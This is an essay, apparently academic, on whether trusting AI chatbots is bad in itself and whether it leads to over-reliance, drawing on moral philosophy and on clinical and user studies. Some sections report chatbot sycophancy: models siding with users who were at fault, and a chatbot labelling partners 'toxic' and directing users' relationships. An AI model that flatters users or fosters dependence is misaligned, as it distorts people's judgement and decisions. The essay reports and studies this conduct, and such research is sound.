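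It is hard to see how Tess's life is worse if she has merely stopped asking questions, and not easy even if she expects goodwill. Readers who think she is worse off may not have fully accepted that the chatbot is flawless, since experience with faulty ones makes her habit look reckless. Moore worried about this sort of bias, so he told his readers to imagine an illusion more complete and lasting than any real one.

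If Tess's life is no worse than Rhona's, trust in AI isn't always bad, but it could still be bad in some lives. Moore held that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts, so trust that makes no difference in Tess's life might matter in a life with other things in it.

### Expecting goodwill from something that has none

An attitude fits its object when the object is the way the attitude presents it. Fear, for example, fits a charging bull but not a moth. Tess's agent-directed trust presents the chatbot as something that wishes her well, has made her a commitment or will respond when she counts on it. If none of this is true of the chatbot, her trust is unfitting. According to the argument from unfittingness, unfitting attitudes are bad in themselves, so her trust is bad in itself.

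An unfitting attitude is not obviously bad in itself. People who fear moths are worse off because fear is unpleasant and because they keep running out of rooms. Without those effects, it is unclear what would be bad about their fear. An unfitting attitude can also be well worth having. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on value describes a demon who will make you suffer severely unless you value him for his own sake. You would have an excellent reason to value him if you could manage it, but he would be no more deserving of it. Many philosophers would call this a reason of the wrong kind, because it concerns whether valuing him benefits you, not whether he merits it.

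A defender of the argument might appeal to a theory that connects fit with value, held by Franz Brentano and several later philosophers, but it wouldn't help. On this theory, to be intrinsically good is to be something it is fitting to value for its own sake, and presumably to be intrinsically bad is to be something it is fitting to regret. Tess's trust would then be bad if it were fitting to regret it. The argument has established only that her trust doesn't fit the chatbot, which is about trust in a chatbot rather than regret about that trust.

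In *The Ideal*, Moore compares three people who have the same beautiful things in mind and feel the same way about them. One rightly believes that the things exist, one merely imagines them, and one wrongly believes that they exist. Moore thought that true belief makes a person's state better than mere imagining does, and that false belief makes it worse. He pictured someone who spends eternity believing she is among splendid scenery and admirable companions, none of which are real. He judged that a universe containing only that person would be much worse than one in which her beliefs were true, partly just because they were false. The falsehood can't be bad for its effects here, because she is never disappointed. Moore's everyday example was "misdirected affection", and Tess's trust in goodwill that isn't there looks like a case of it.

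Moore admitted that the matter rests on reflective judgement. A woman who wouldn't mind having an impostor for a husband, provided she never found out, will disagree with him, and he has no further premise to offer her. Even if he is right, his view is not enough for the critic of AI. He distinguished errors of judgement, in which a person credits something with good qualities it lacks, from errors of taste, in which she admires qualities that are really ugly. He thought most errors of taste were considerable evils, but that an error of judgement spoils a state that still contains a great good.

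Tess wrongly believes the chatbot has goodwill. This is an error of judgement, because goodwill would be worth appreciating if the chatbot had it. A user who loved her chatbot for its flattery might instead be making an error of taste. So Moore could count Tess's false belief as a flaw and still rank her state of mind above that of Rhona, who appreciates nothing in particular when she reads about her pills.

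Moore's objection also depends on belief, since he thought that a person who merely imagines beautiful things loses nothing if they don't exist. Philosophers disagree about whether trust is a belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, Pamela Hieronymi is among those who think it is, while Jones treats it as closer to an emotion, and Holton gives the example of trusting a friend to be sincere without believing that she will be. Perhaps Tess can't shake the feeling that the chatbot cares about her, but would sincerely say, if asked, that it doesn't. In that case she believes nothing false about it, so Moore's objection doesn't apply to her.

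Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, judged such feelings more harshly, on different grounds. Sony was then selling a robot dog called AIBO, which it advertised as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts", and some researchers hoped that robot pets would comfort lonely old people. Sparrow argued that owners could benefit much from such a pet only by deluding themselves, consciously or not, about what it was. He thought that indulging in this delusion breaches a "(weak) duty" to oneself to see the world accurately. Breaching a duty can be wrong even when it causes no harm, so on this view a mistake about a machine could also be a moral failing.

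The person has to be at fault for that to happen. If a company's advertising convinced Tess that her chatbot cared about her, the company deceived her and she may not have breached the duty. Sparrow also blames those who design and make the robots. His argument fits users who could know better and prefer not to, such as a widower who avoids thinking about whether software can miss him because, whenever he does, he realises that it can't. The widower's trust may well be bad in one respect, but the duty is weak, so other considerations could outweigh it.

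### Letting something else do the thinking

Unquestioning trust involves no expectation of goodwill. The natural objection to it is that a person who has stopped questioning has stopped thinking for herself. Immanuel Kant made the classic case for thinking for oneself in his essay *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784). He defined enlightenment as leaving behind immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without someone else's guidance, and he held people responsible for their immaturity when they lacked courage rather than intelligence. His examples of comfortable immaturity include relying on a doctor to decide one's diet and on a book in place of one's own understanding, and the patient's chatbot partly fills both roles.

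An argument against trust along these lines has three premises. The first is that it is good in itself for people to use their own understanding. The second is that someone who trusts unquestioningly lets someone else's conclusion replace her own. The third is that a correct conclusion doesn't make up for what she loses. Without the third premise, the argument would not apply to Tess, whose conclusions are always correct.

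But Rhona didn't work out the pharmacology either. She read the answer and took the pill, as Tess did. If using one's own understanding means reaching one's own conclusions, neither woman did, and the argument counts against reliance as much as against trust. It also counts against taking a pharmacist's word. Kant's emphasis on courage suggests a better version of the argument, in which what matters is being ready to think for oneself, whether or not the occasion arises. Rhona has kept that readiness, while Tess has partly given it up, at least about her pills.

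Whether that is a loss depends on why she gave it up. Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) explains how someone can rationally submit to another's judgement. Raz was writing mainly about legal and political authority, and he held that an authority is normally legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working things out themselves. They should then let its directives replace their own assessment of the reasons, rather than weigh the directives alongside those reasons. For example, two people who take a quarrel to an arbitrator would defeat the purpose if each weighed the ruling against his original case.

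Simple arithmetic supports letting a source replace one's own assessment, though doing so sounds extreme. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 in 100 yes-or-no questions about drug interactions correctly, a patient would get 70 right on her own, and their errors are unrelated. They will disagree on about 32 questions, and the chatbot will be right on 28 or 29 of those. If she always defers, she gets 95 right. If she follows her own view in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she gets about 82 or 83 right. With Tess's flawless chatbot, every departure from its answers would be an error.

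Raz thought that people who defer can still notice mistakes. He distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds a column of whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, however small the error. But finding an error of several thousand might take a laborious check. People can therefore reject clearly wrong answers without redoing every sum. Tess could too, since strong enough evidence still changes the mind of someone who trusts unquestioningly.

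In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski extended Raz's account from action to belief. On this account, if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by believing what an authority believes than by working it out herself, the authority's belief gives her a reason that replaces her own reasons on the question. Zagzebski argues that anyone who thinks at all has to trust her own faculties, and that if she finds someone else's are better on some subject, it would be inconsistent to refuse to trust those too.

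It is doubtful whether a chatbot believes anything, so Zagzebski's wording doesn't quite fit. But her justification depends on which source is more likely to be right, and that could be a program or a printed table of drug interactions. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who set aside all their own reasons have no way to notice when an authority says something monstrous. Raz's point about clear mistakes partly answers her, if people set aside only their reasons on the question at hand and keep the rest of what they know.

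Arnon Keren uses the same idea to explain trust itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on trust, he holds that trusting someone means believing she is trustworthy and responding to "preemptive" reasons against taking precautions, such as monitoring her or weighing the evidence again. If Tess leaves the leaflet in the packet because she trusts the chatbot in this way, she is still responding to reasons. Rhona leaves it there too, but only because nothing has prompted her to look. These defences work only if Tess had good grounds for thinking the chatbot trustworthy. If she stopped questioning it because it wrote fluently, Kant's complaint still applies, even though she is never wrong about her pills.

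Raz also allowed that on some questions it matters more that people decide for themselves than that they decide correctly. Suppose Tess and Rhona each ask the flawless chatbot whether to forgive a brother, and each forgives him because it correctly recommends doing so. Something still seems to be missing, since neither woman forgave her brother because of anything she had come to see in him. The loss is easier to feel here than in the case of the pills. But Rhona suffers it too, so it gives people a reason not to let a chatbot make such decisions, whether or not they trust it.

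Many feminist philosophers think that people become and remain autonomous only with the support of others they can trust, although Kant's ideal can make autonomy look like something people achieve alone. Autonomy requires adequate options and relevant knowledge, and nobody can supply all of these alone. For example, a housebound patient who can find out at night whether two medicines are safe to take together can make one more decision herself.

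This relational view also gives a reason for caution, because it holds that oppressive surroundings can undermine autonomy. A woman might ask a chatbot about everything because her husband has convinced her that she is too stupid to think. Good answers may help her, but they don't restore her confidence in her own judgement.

### Paying respect to a machine

People sometimes refuse to monitor a friend because it would be disrespectful. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, J. L. Austin and Elizabeth Anscombe both thought that refusing to believe a person can insult her. If trust expresses respect, it may be valuable in itself, apart from the cooperation it makes possible. A critic of trust in AI can accept this and argue that machines don't merit respect, so Tess's trust is misplaced respect, which is bad in itself.

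The conclusion that trusting an AI is bad in itself is also stronger than the reasons for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry suggests that if trust is unjustified, the respect it shows is misplaced and the trust loses its intrinsic value. But losing that value doesn't make the trust bad. Someone who holds a door open for a mannequin has wasted a courtesy but done nothing wrong. Similarly, a patient who checks the leaflet can't insult her chatbot, so she has one less reason to trust it than she would have with her sister, but that isn't a reason against trusting it. The entry calls its suggestion speculative because philosophers have written little about whether trust is worthwhile in itself.

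Religious objections to idolatry give little reason to think that misplaced trust in an AI is bad in itself. Believers who condemn bowing to a statue usually think it worse than pointless, but that's because they tend to think worship belongs to God alone, so the idolater gives away something he owes to God. Trust isn't exclusive in this way, and Tess can trust a chatbot without trusting her sister any less.

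More recently, Sparrow has argued in *Virtue and Vice in our relationship with robots* that cruelty to a robot is vicious even if it never makes anyone crueller to people or animals, but he sees no reason to praise someone for being kind to one. So people can behave badly towards a machine even if they can't hurt it, and a critic who thinks trusting an AI is bad in itself has to say whether trust is more like the cruelty or the kindness.

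Moore had drawn a similar distinction. In *The Ideal* he judged cruelty equally odious whether the pain being enjoyed is real or imaginary, but he thought affection was worth less when its object wasn't real. A cruel person doesn't need a real victim to take pleasure in something evil. Someone who trusts a chatbot takes no pleasure in anything evil, so her trust is more like kindness.

In *Virtues and vices in our relationships with robots*, a talk on the same asymmetry, Sparrow says that even kindness towards robots is "at best morally neutral", and he thinks it can sometimes be worse. He argues that virtue requires practical wisdom, which people may fail to exercise if they lose sight of the difference between a representation and reality. Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue*, a reply to Sparrow, asks how much illusion it takes to prevent virtue. It probably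 takes a good deal. Someone who thanks her chatbot out of habit, knowing what it is, hasn't lost sight of the difference. If Tess truly believes that the chatbot deserves her respect, she has lost sight of it. But her fault is then a false belief about the chatbot, so the complaint about respect adds nothing to the one about unfittingness.

### How much of the charge survives

If trust means agent-directed trust, Moore's version of the argument from unfittingness still holds for users who believe that the chatbot has goodwill, and Sparrow's appeal to duty still holds for those who deceive themselves. Both arguments identify a flaw in the trust, but neither shows that the trust is bad overall.

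If trust means unquestioning trust, only Kant's argument applies. It counts against trusting AI where people ought to decide for themselves, or where they stopped questioning for no good reason. Even there, it mostly counts against mere reliance too, so it does little to support the advice to rely on AI without trusting it.

Unquestioning trust may also have value. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out an argument that some trust is valuable for its own sake. Trust succeeds when the trusted party does what the truster is counting on. If it succeeds because the truster is good at trusting, it is an achievement, and achievements are valuable for their own sake. The argument doesn't require the trusted party to have a mind. Suppose both women spent their first months comparing the chatbot's answers with the leaflets, and only Tess concluded that she could stop questioning the answers.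 Her trust would be an achievement that Rhona lacked.

The premise about achievements is doubtful, since trivial or wicked achievements may have no value for their own sake. The argument also wouldn't apply to Tess if she had trusted the chatbot only because it was polite, because she would have trusted a polite chatbot that gave wrong answers just as readily, and would have got forty years of correct answers by luck.

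## Whether trust leads to over-reliance

Trusting an AI system could be harmless in itself and still have bad effects. If the patient trusts her chatbot, she might not read the leaflet that comes with her medicine. If the chatbot then wrongly says that two medicines are safe to combine, she could take them together. People who warn against trusting AI are probably more often worried about this than about whether a chatbot can have goodwill.

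The argument against trusting AI has three premises: people who trust an AI system check its output less, more of its errors get through as a result, and the harm from those errors outweighs the time saved by checking less. If all three are true, it seems that we should discourage people from trusting AI.

Over-reliance means acting on a wrong AI output when the user could have known or found out that it was wrong. A patient who checks her chatbot's answer against the leaflet and with a pharmacist hasn't over-relied on it if all three are wrong. Researchers also use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. They first described it in aviation and later in medicine, where they can compare a doctor's answer with a known diagnosis.

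The premise that trusting AI makes people check it less is true almost by definition if trust means unquestioning trust, but it might be false for agent-directed trust, since someone can expect goodwill and still check. Experiments are needed to find out how many errors people miss, and whether that depends much on how much trust they report.

### When the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes an experiment from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate output critically. Along with their usual reference sources, they could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half had access to sound recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had planted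 errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The physicians with sound recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70% of the participants looked at the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

The 14-point difference is hard to interpret because no group worked without AI. A physician who recognized a wrong recommendation and ignored it would probably still score lower than a colleague who had been given the right answer. So part of the difference may be because the group given wrong recommendations never received correct advice, and only the rest is over-reliance.

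An older experiment on mammograms lacks the same comparison, but its effects were much larger. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on clinicians who use AI, describes the experiment. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Unless the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions were unusually hard to read, inexperienced radiologists working alone would surely have got fewer than four out of five of them wrong.

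In a smaller study, ten breast-screening readers in the British health service examined the same 60 cases with and without prompts from an AI system. On the cases where the system had missed a cancer, their median detection rate was 71% without the system and 39% with it. They were missing cancers that they could find by themselves, which is over-reliance in the strict sense. The system had marked nothing in these cases, and the readers seem to have taken that as a sign that no cancer was there. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong, so the figures don't predict how often this happens in a clinic.

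The premise that errors get through when people check less therefore has reasonable support, but the problem isn't specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The advice reduced their accuracy by a similar amount either way. Few people would conclude from this that junior doctors should never trust senior ones. A defender of the risk argument could reply that a senior doctor's bad advice affects one ward at a time, whereas a faulty chatbot gives the same bad advice to everyone who asks. That is a good reason to worry more about errors in AI, but it concerns the number of people affected rather than trust.

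### Whether trust is what stops people checking

These experiments varied whether the advice was right but not how much participants trusted it, so they don't show whether trust caused participants to follow bad advice. A physician in Pakistan might have followed a bad recommendation because she trusted the chatbot, because the recommendation suggested a diagnosis she then found hard to dismiss, or because she was short of time, which trusting the chatbot less would not have changed.

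Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire and use the answers to predict what people will do. Benk, Kerstan and colleagues (2023), in *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI*, collected 1,156 studies that measured people's trust in AI systems, and left out studies that measured only reliance. They distinguish the two, as most philosophers do. A trust questionnaire could therefore mismeasure over-reliance, missing people who say they are sceptical but follow the AI's advice anyway, and wrongly counting people who report high trust but check everything important.

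An experiment on flattery found the first of these patterns. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, asked 801 people to imagine being a particular person in one of four disputes. Users of an online forum had judged that person to be in the wrong. Participants read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. Some were told that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had, although AI had generated all the replies.

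Participants who thought an AI system had written the reply trusted its source less than those who thought a person had. On seven-point scales, they rated its competence about half a point lower and its integrity about one point lower. Yet approval swayed both groups, and they did not differ significantly in how strongly they felt they were in the right, or in how willing they were to apologise or make amends. The study could have missed a small difference, but lower trust evidently did little to protect people from being swayed.

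Trust and influence can also rise together without one causing the other. In another of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version to take the user's side and another not to. People who talked to the flattering version felt more in the right afterwards, by about one point out of seven, and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the chatbot more and were keener to use it again. But the flattery may have produced each effect separately. Participants rated their trust after the conversation, so the ratings may reflect how much they enjoyed being agreed with.

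Attitudes may still matter. In the experiment with the two labels, flattery had a stronger effect on participants who saw its source as objective. Seeing a source as objective is close to predictive trust, or confident reliance. In a similar experiment with 804 people, those with a favourable attitude to AI were more inclined to believe a flattering reply that said they had been in the right. But participants who saw their source as objective may have differed from the others in ways the researchers did not control, so these results are weaker evidence than a comparison between randomly assigned groups.

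Some of this may not be over-reliance. The chatbot that didn't flatter people disapproved of what they had done, so its disapproval may explain some of the difference. Also, nobody had judged the real conflicts independently, so some of the people who came away feeling they were in the right may have been right. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point, because the forum's users had at least reached a verdict on them.

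The experiments show how trust can grow for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Participants often described the flattering chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. The researchers also tested 11 models on 2,000 disputes in which forum users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. On average, the models took that person's side in 51% of them. Those models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so the figure may not hold for newer ones. But a user who likes being agreed with has the same reason to trust any model that agrees with her.

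### Handing over judgement in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations that members of the public had with the chatbot Claude, rather than situations researchers had set up for an experiment. Claude is made by Anthropic, where several of the researchers worked. The team used an automated tool to look for conversations that could lead users to form false beliefs about reality, make value judgements that were not really their own, or act in ways that did not fit their values.

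Some users asked the chatbot what to write to someone they were attracted to, sent the message nearly word for word, and came back for the next one, sometimes for more than a hundred exchanges. Others asked permission for everyday decisions and told the chatbot that it knew better than they did. In some conversations, the chatbot called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. A few users regretted sending messages it had drafted, saying things like "it wasn't me".

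Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the conversation could seriously distort a user's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. That is still up to 1,500 conversations in the sample, and far more people use chatbots than the sample includes. Rates were much higher than average in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. In a separate set of conversations that users had given feedback on, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues do not know why. The people who gave feedback may have changed, or users in general may have come to trust AI more.

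These figures mostly measure the potential for harm, not the rate of over-reliance, because a transcript rarely shows what a user did next. If the patient asks about two medicines and gets a wrong answer, the transcript looks the same whether she then reads the leaflet or takes the pill at once. The researchers also don't treat deference as bad in itself. By their definition, a user loses nothing if she asks for a decision, understands what she is doing and gets a decision that suits her values.

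The conversations give some support to the worry that users won't correct the problem themselves. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to conversations in general. As in the flattery experiments, people seem to like some exchanges that are bad for them, at least at the time. A company that trains its models on such ratings may end up with a chatbot that encourages users to defer to it.

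### Whether people lose the skill to check

Being willing to check an AI system's answers doesn't help someone who has forgotten how. Long reliance on the system might cause this loss of skill, often called deskilling, without anyone noticing while the system works well. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

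Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced a program that marks possible growths on the doctor's screen during colonoscopies, and used it on some days but not others. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without AI in the roughly three months before the program arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the 795 examinations before and 22.4% of the 648 after. All 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the program, but the study didn't measure their attention or their trust.

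Much else changed over the same months. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the start of 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Doctors using the AI program found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the program helped at all, something else was lowering detection even when doctors used it. That could have been a loss of skill for which the program only partly compensated, but busier doctors and different patients could have produced the same pattern.

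The researchers can partly answer this. The later patients included a larger share of men, who tend to have more adenomas, so detection should have risen, if anything. The drop also remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But that adjustment doesn't account for how rushed the doctors were, and the researchers had no data on how long each examination took.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a study planned in advance, found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The study measured the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least five millimetres. For the experienced doctors, this share was 28.3% before AI,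 26.7% with it and 27.2% after. For the inexperienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it, which after adjustment was no different from their starting rate. The program therefore helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on, but seems to have had no lasting effect on their skill, good or bad.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. The Polish data are consistent with a fall of between 11% and 47% in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian data on experienced doctors are consistent with anything from a fall of 24% to a rise of 12% in the odds of finding a polyp. Although the outcomes differ, a fall of 15% or 20% would fit both sets of data. In Poland, the program was also available on some days and not others, whereas the Norwegian doctors knew it had been taken away. Perhaps the Polish doctors had grown used to leaving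 part of the search to the program and didn't adjust on the days without it. That habit would be easier to correct than a loss of skill.

Data from other doctors also show encouraging signs. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on work by Okumura and colleagues, describes their results as reassuring. For now, loss of skill is a reasonable worry supported by one striking result, which the best-designed study so far did not confirm.

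### Rejecting good advice

A patient who distrusts her chatbot might refuse a medicine that would have helped her, even though the chatbot correctly told her it was safe. This under-reliance is harder to notice than over-reliance because nobody investigates a treatment a patient didn't take. The risk argument omits under-reliance, since it compares the harm from errors only with the time people save.

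*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a randomised trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, suggests how much people can lose by relying too little on AI. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with only ordinary reference sources and some with GPT-4 as well. As Sánchez reports, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. On these cases, physicians would have done much better by adopting the model's answers.

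GPT-4 is now an old model, and diagnosing a written case is easier than examining a patient, who may not mention every symptom. It is also unclear how much of the gap was due to under-reliance. Some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. Others may have asked the model poor questions and never seen the answer it gave the researchers, so they had no correct output to reject. Goh and colleagues proposed both explanations but tested neither. Still, the estimated gap between the model and the physicians without it was 16 points, slightly more than the 14-point gap between physicians given sound and flawed advice in the trial in Pakistan. The two figures come from different cases and measure different things, but nothing in them suggests that following bad advice is the larger problem.

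The strongest evidence of what people could lose by avoiding AI comes from breast screening. The Swedish MASAI trial of 105,934 women compared reading mammograms with AI support to the usual procedure of reading them twice. Sánchez reports that readers with AI support found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under the usual procedure, and had a 44% lower reading workload. At those rates, a programme that refused the AI system would find about 140 fewer cancers per 100,000 women screened.

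In the trial, a health service cut the human effort spent on each mammogram by nearly half and seems to have missed no more cancers as a result. Cancers that came to light between screening rounds were slightly rarer with AI support, at 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76, although the difference could be due to chance. Nobody yet knows whether fewer women will die, and some of the additional cancers found might never have caused harm.

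The benefit in colonoscopy is smaller and less certain. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis) of 20 randomised trials, in which doctors found an adenoma in about 8 more patients per hundred when they used AI. They suspect part of this difference arose because doctors in such trials had already become worse at working without AI. The gain can be modest in ordinary practice. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* covers 17,604 examinations, in which doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients when they used AI and 27.3% when they did not. Most of the additional growths were tiny. Doctors using AI found no additional advanced adenomas, which are the most likely to matter, so a patient whose doctor refused to use it may have lost little.

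### What reduces over-reliance

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't always prevent over-reliance. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about the strengths and faults of language models, and planted errors still lowered their scores. The course may still have helped, since untrained physicians might have done worse, but the trial didn't include any. General knowledge of a model's faults evidently wasn't enough for the physicians to work out which of six answers to doubt.

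A later trial gave physicians that information. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes how 72 physicians, all trained in using AI, worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, and an accuracy rating and traffic-light colour for each recommendation. The ratings came from three other language models of different makes. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher.

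The trial is encouraging, though it's hard to tell which of the cues helped. The physicians may also have shifted their reliance from one AI system to three others rather than thinking harder. That is sensible as long as the three models don't make the same mistakes as the first. If they do, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong answer and will probably check it less carefully than she would have with no light. So the cues may make the remaining errors harder to catch, and they require running three more models for every answer.

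Explanations have a weaker record, although seeing why a system reached its answer should help a user judge whether the reasons are good. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (Peters and Visser, 2023) reports that explanations raised trust in some experiments, lowered it in others and made no difference in the rest. These mixed effects would be fine if trust rose when a system was right and fell when it was wrong, but many explanations are approximations that a separate program computes after the system has answered, and two methods can give contradictory explanations of the same answer. Sánchez points out that a persuasive explanation may therefore raise trust without helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

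Making a chatbot sound less human or telling people that it is a chatbot also does not seem to be enough. Cheng and colleagues compared warm, human-sounding replies with neutral, machine-like ones, and flattery affected people's judgement of the dispute about equally in both styles.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. A physician could write down her own diagnosis first and treat any disagreement as a reason to look again. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study such methods, known as cognitive forcing, as a protection against loss of skill. The physician keeps practising and has her own diagnosis to compare with the system's, but she does work that the system might have saved her. The approach also won't help a patient who knows no pharmacology and has no diagnosis of her own to write down.

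### Whether to discourage trust

The weakest premise of the risk argument is that the harm from errors outweighs what people gain by not checking. In the experiments that found large effects, researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a useful system's would be. It was wrong in half the cases in Pakistan and in 12 of the 40 test mammograms. If the average loss of 14 points in Pakistan shrank in proportion to the number of errors, advice that was wrong in one case out of 20 would lead to a loss of 1.4 points, and sound advice in the other 19 cases could easily make up for that.

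The loss might not shrink in proportion as errors become rarer. A physician who has seen 19 good answers has more reason to trust the twentieth, so she may be more likely to miss a rare error than a common one. A single error can also be fatal, while she saves only a few minutes on each case. The premise is probably true in some fields, but the Swedish screening trial is a clear exception. Anyone who applies the premise to AI in general has to explain why gains like those in that trial don't count.

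The premise is more plausible when people ask a chatbot about their own behaviour. The models that Cheng and colleagues tested sided with users in about half of the disputes where the forum had found them at fault. A user can't look up whether she owes her brother an apology. She can ask a friend, but she has less reason to if the chatbot has just convinced her that she was right.

Even where all three premises hold, it doesn't follow that discouraging trust is the remedy. The people who trusted an AI source less were no harder to flatter, so lower trust may not lead to more checking. Peters and Visser argue that to avoid over-reliance, a user needs to be able to spot reasons not to rely on a particular answer, and that a general unwillingness to rely on AI doesn't give her that ability.

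If a general warning does change what people do, it may make them reject advice they should have accepted. Suppose a warning makes physicians reject, more or less at random, one in ten of the recommendations they would otherwise have accepted. If nine out of ten recommendations are right, they will reject nine good ones for every bad one. In an experiment where half the advice is wrong, the same warning would look much better, because they would reject only one good recommendation for every bad one.

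## Whether an exchange can be understood and believed without trust

Even a good case for discouraging trust in AI would be pointless if nobody could follow the advice. Some people think nobody can, because an interaction without trust isn't meaningful.

People call an exchange meaningful if it makes sense, if it is useful, or if it matters to them personally. Asking a stranger the time makes sense and is useful, but it rarely matters much to anyone. A last conversation with a dying parent may matter a great deal without being useful. Trust could be necessary for one of these kinds of meaning and not for the others. Making sense is the most basic kind, since a patient who can't understand her chatbot's answer can hardly use it or care about it.

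The argument that understanding a speaker requires trusting him has two premises. The first is that the hearer has to presume things about him that she hasn't checked, such as that he is trying to answer her question. The second is that presuming such things without checking means trusting him.

### What a hearer has to presume

Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, described the best-known presumption of this kind in lectures in 1967. He thought people in a conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle, roughly, to contribute what the conversation's purpose requires at that point. This includes being truthful, relevant and clear, and giving enough information but not too much. In one of his examples, a man beside his car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by hasn't said the garage is open, but the driver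 understands that it probably is, because otherwise the reply would be irrelevant to his problem.

People interpret chatbots' answers in the same way. If the patient asks whether she can take two medicines and the chatbot answers "Leave four hours between them", she treats this as a relevant answer and infers that she can take both on the same day.

Donald Davidson argued that understanding depends on an even more basic presumption, that speakers are mostly right about the world. He imagined an interpreter who has to work out an unknown language from what its speakers say and when they say it. She notices that they accept a certain sentence whenever it rains. She can conclude that the sentence means "it is raining" only if she assumes that they are usually right about the weather. If they might be wrong about almost everything, she has no reason to prefer one translation to another. Davidson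 called this assumption the principle of charity and wrote that "charity is forced on us."

The principle also applies to speakers of one's own language. Ketches and yawls are similar sailing boats. If a ketch sails past and a friend with good eyesight admires "that handsome yawl", he may have misjudged the position of a mast, but he may just as easily use the word "yawl" a little differently from the listener. She has to decide how much error to attribute to him before she can decide what he meant.

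Harold Garfinkel, an American sociologist, had his students find out what happens when someone stops making such presumptions. *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures* (Garfinkel, 2019), which he wrote for a congress in 1959, describes how 23 students asked people they knew to clarify ordinary remarks, without letting on that this was unusual. One student asked a woman in the same car pool what she meant by saying she had had a flat tyre. She looked stunned, then replied with some hostility that a flat tyre was a flat tyre. A man who had cheerfully asked "How are you?" went red when the student asked whether he meant health, money or peace of mind. He said he had only been trying to be polite and didn't give a damn.

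These people had good reason to expect better, because ordinary talk leaves most things out. *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (Garfinkel, 1967) describes a husband telling his wife that their son Dana managed to put a penny in a parking meter without being lifted up. She asks whether he took Dana to the record store. To follow this, one has to know that Dana is four, that he used to be too short to reach the meter, and that the husband had stopped at the record store that day. Garfinkel wrote, "Persons show each other a little and trust each other to know 'the rest.'"

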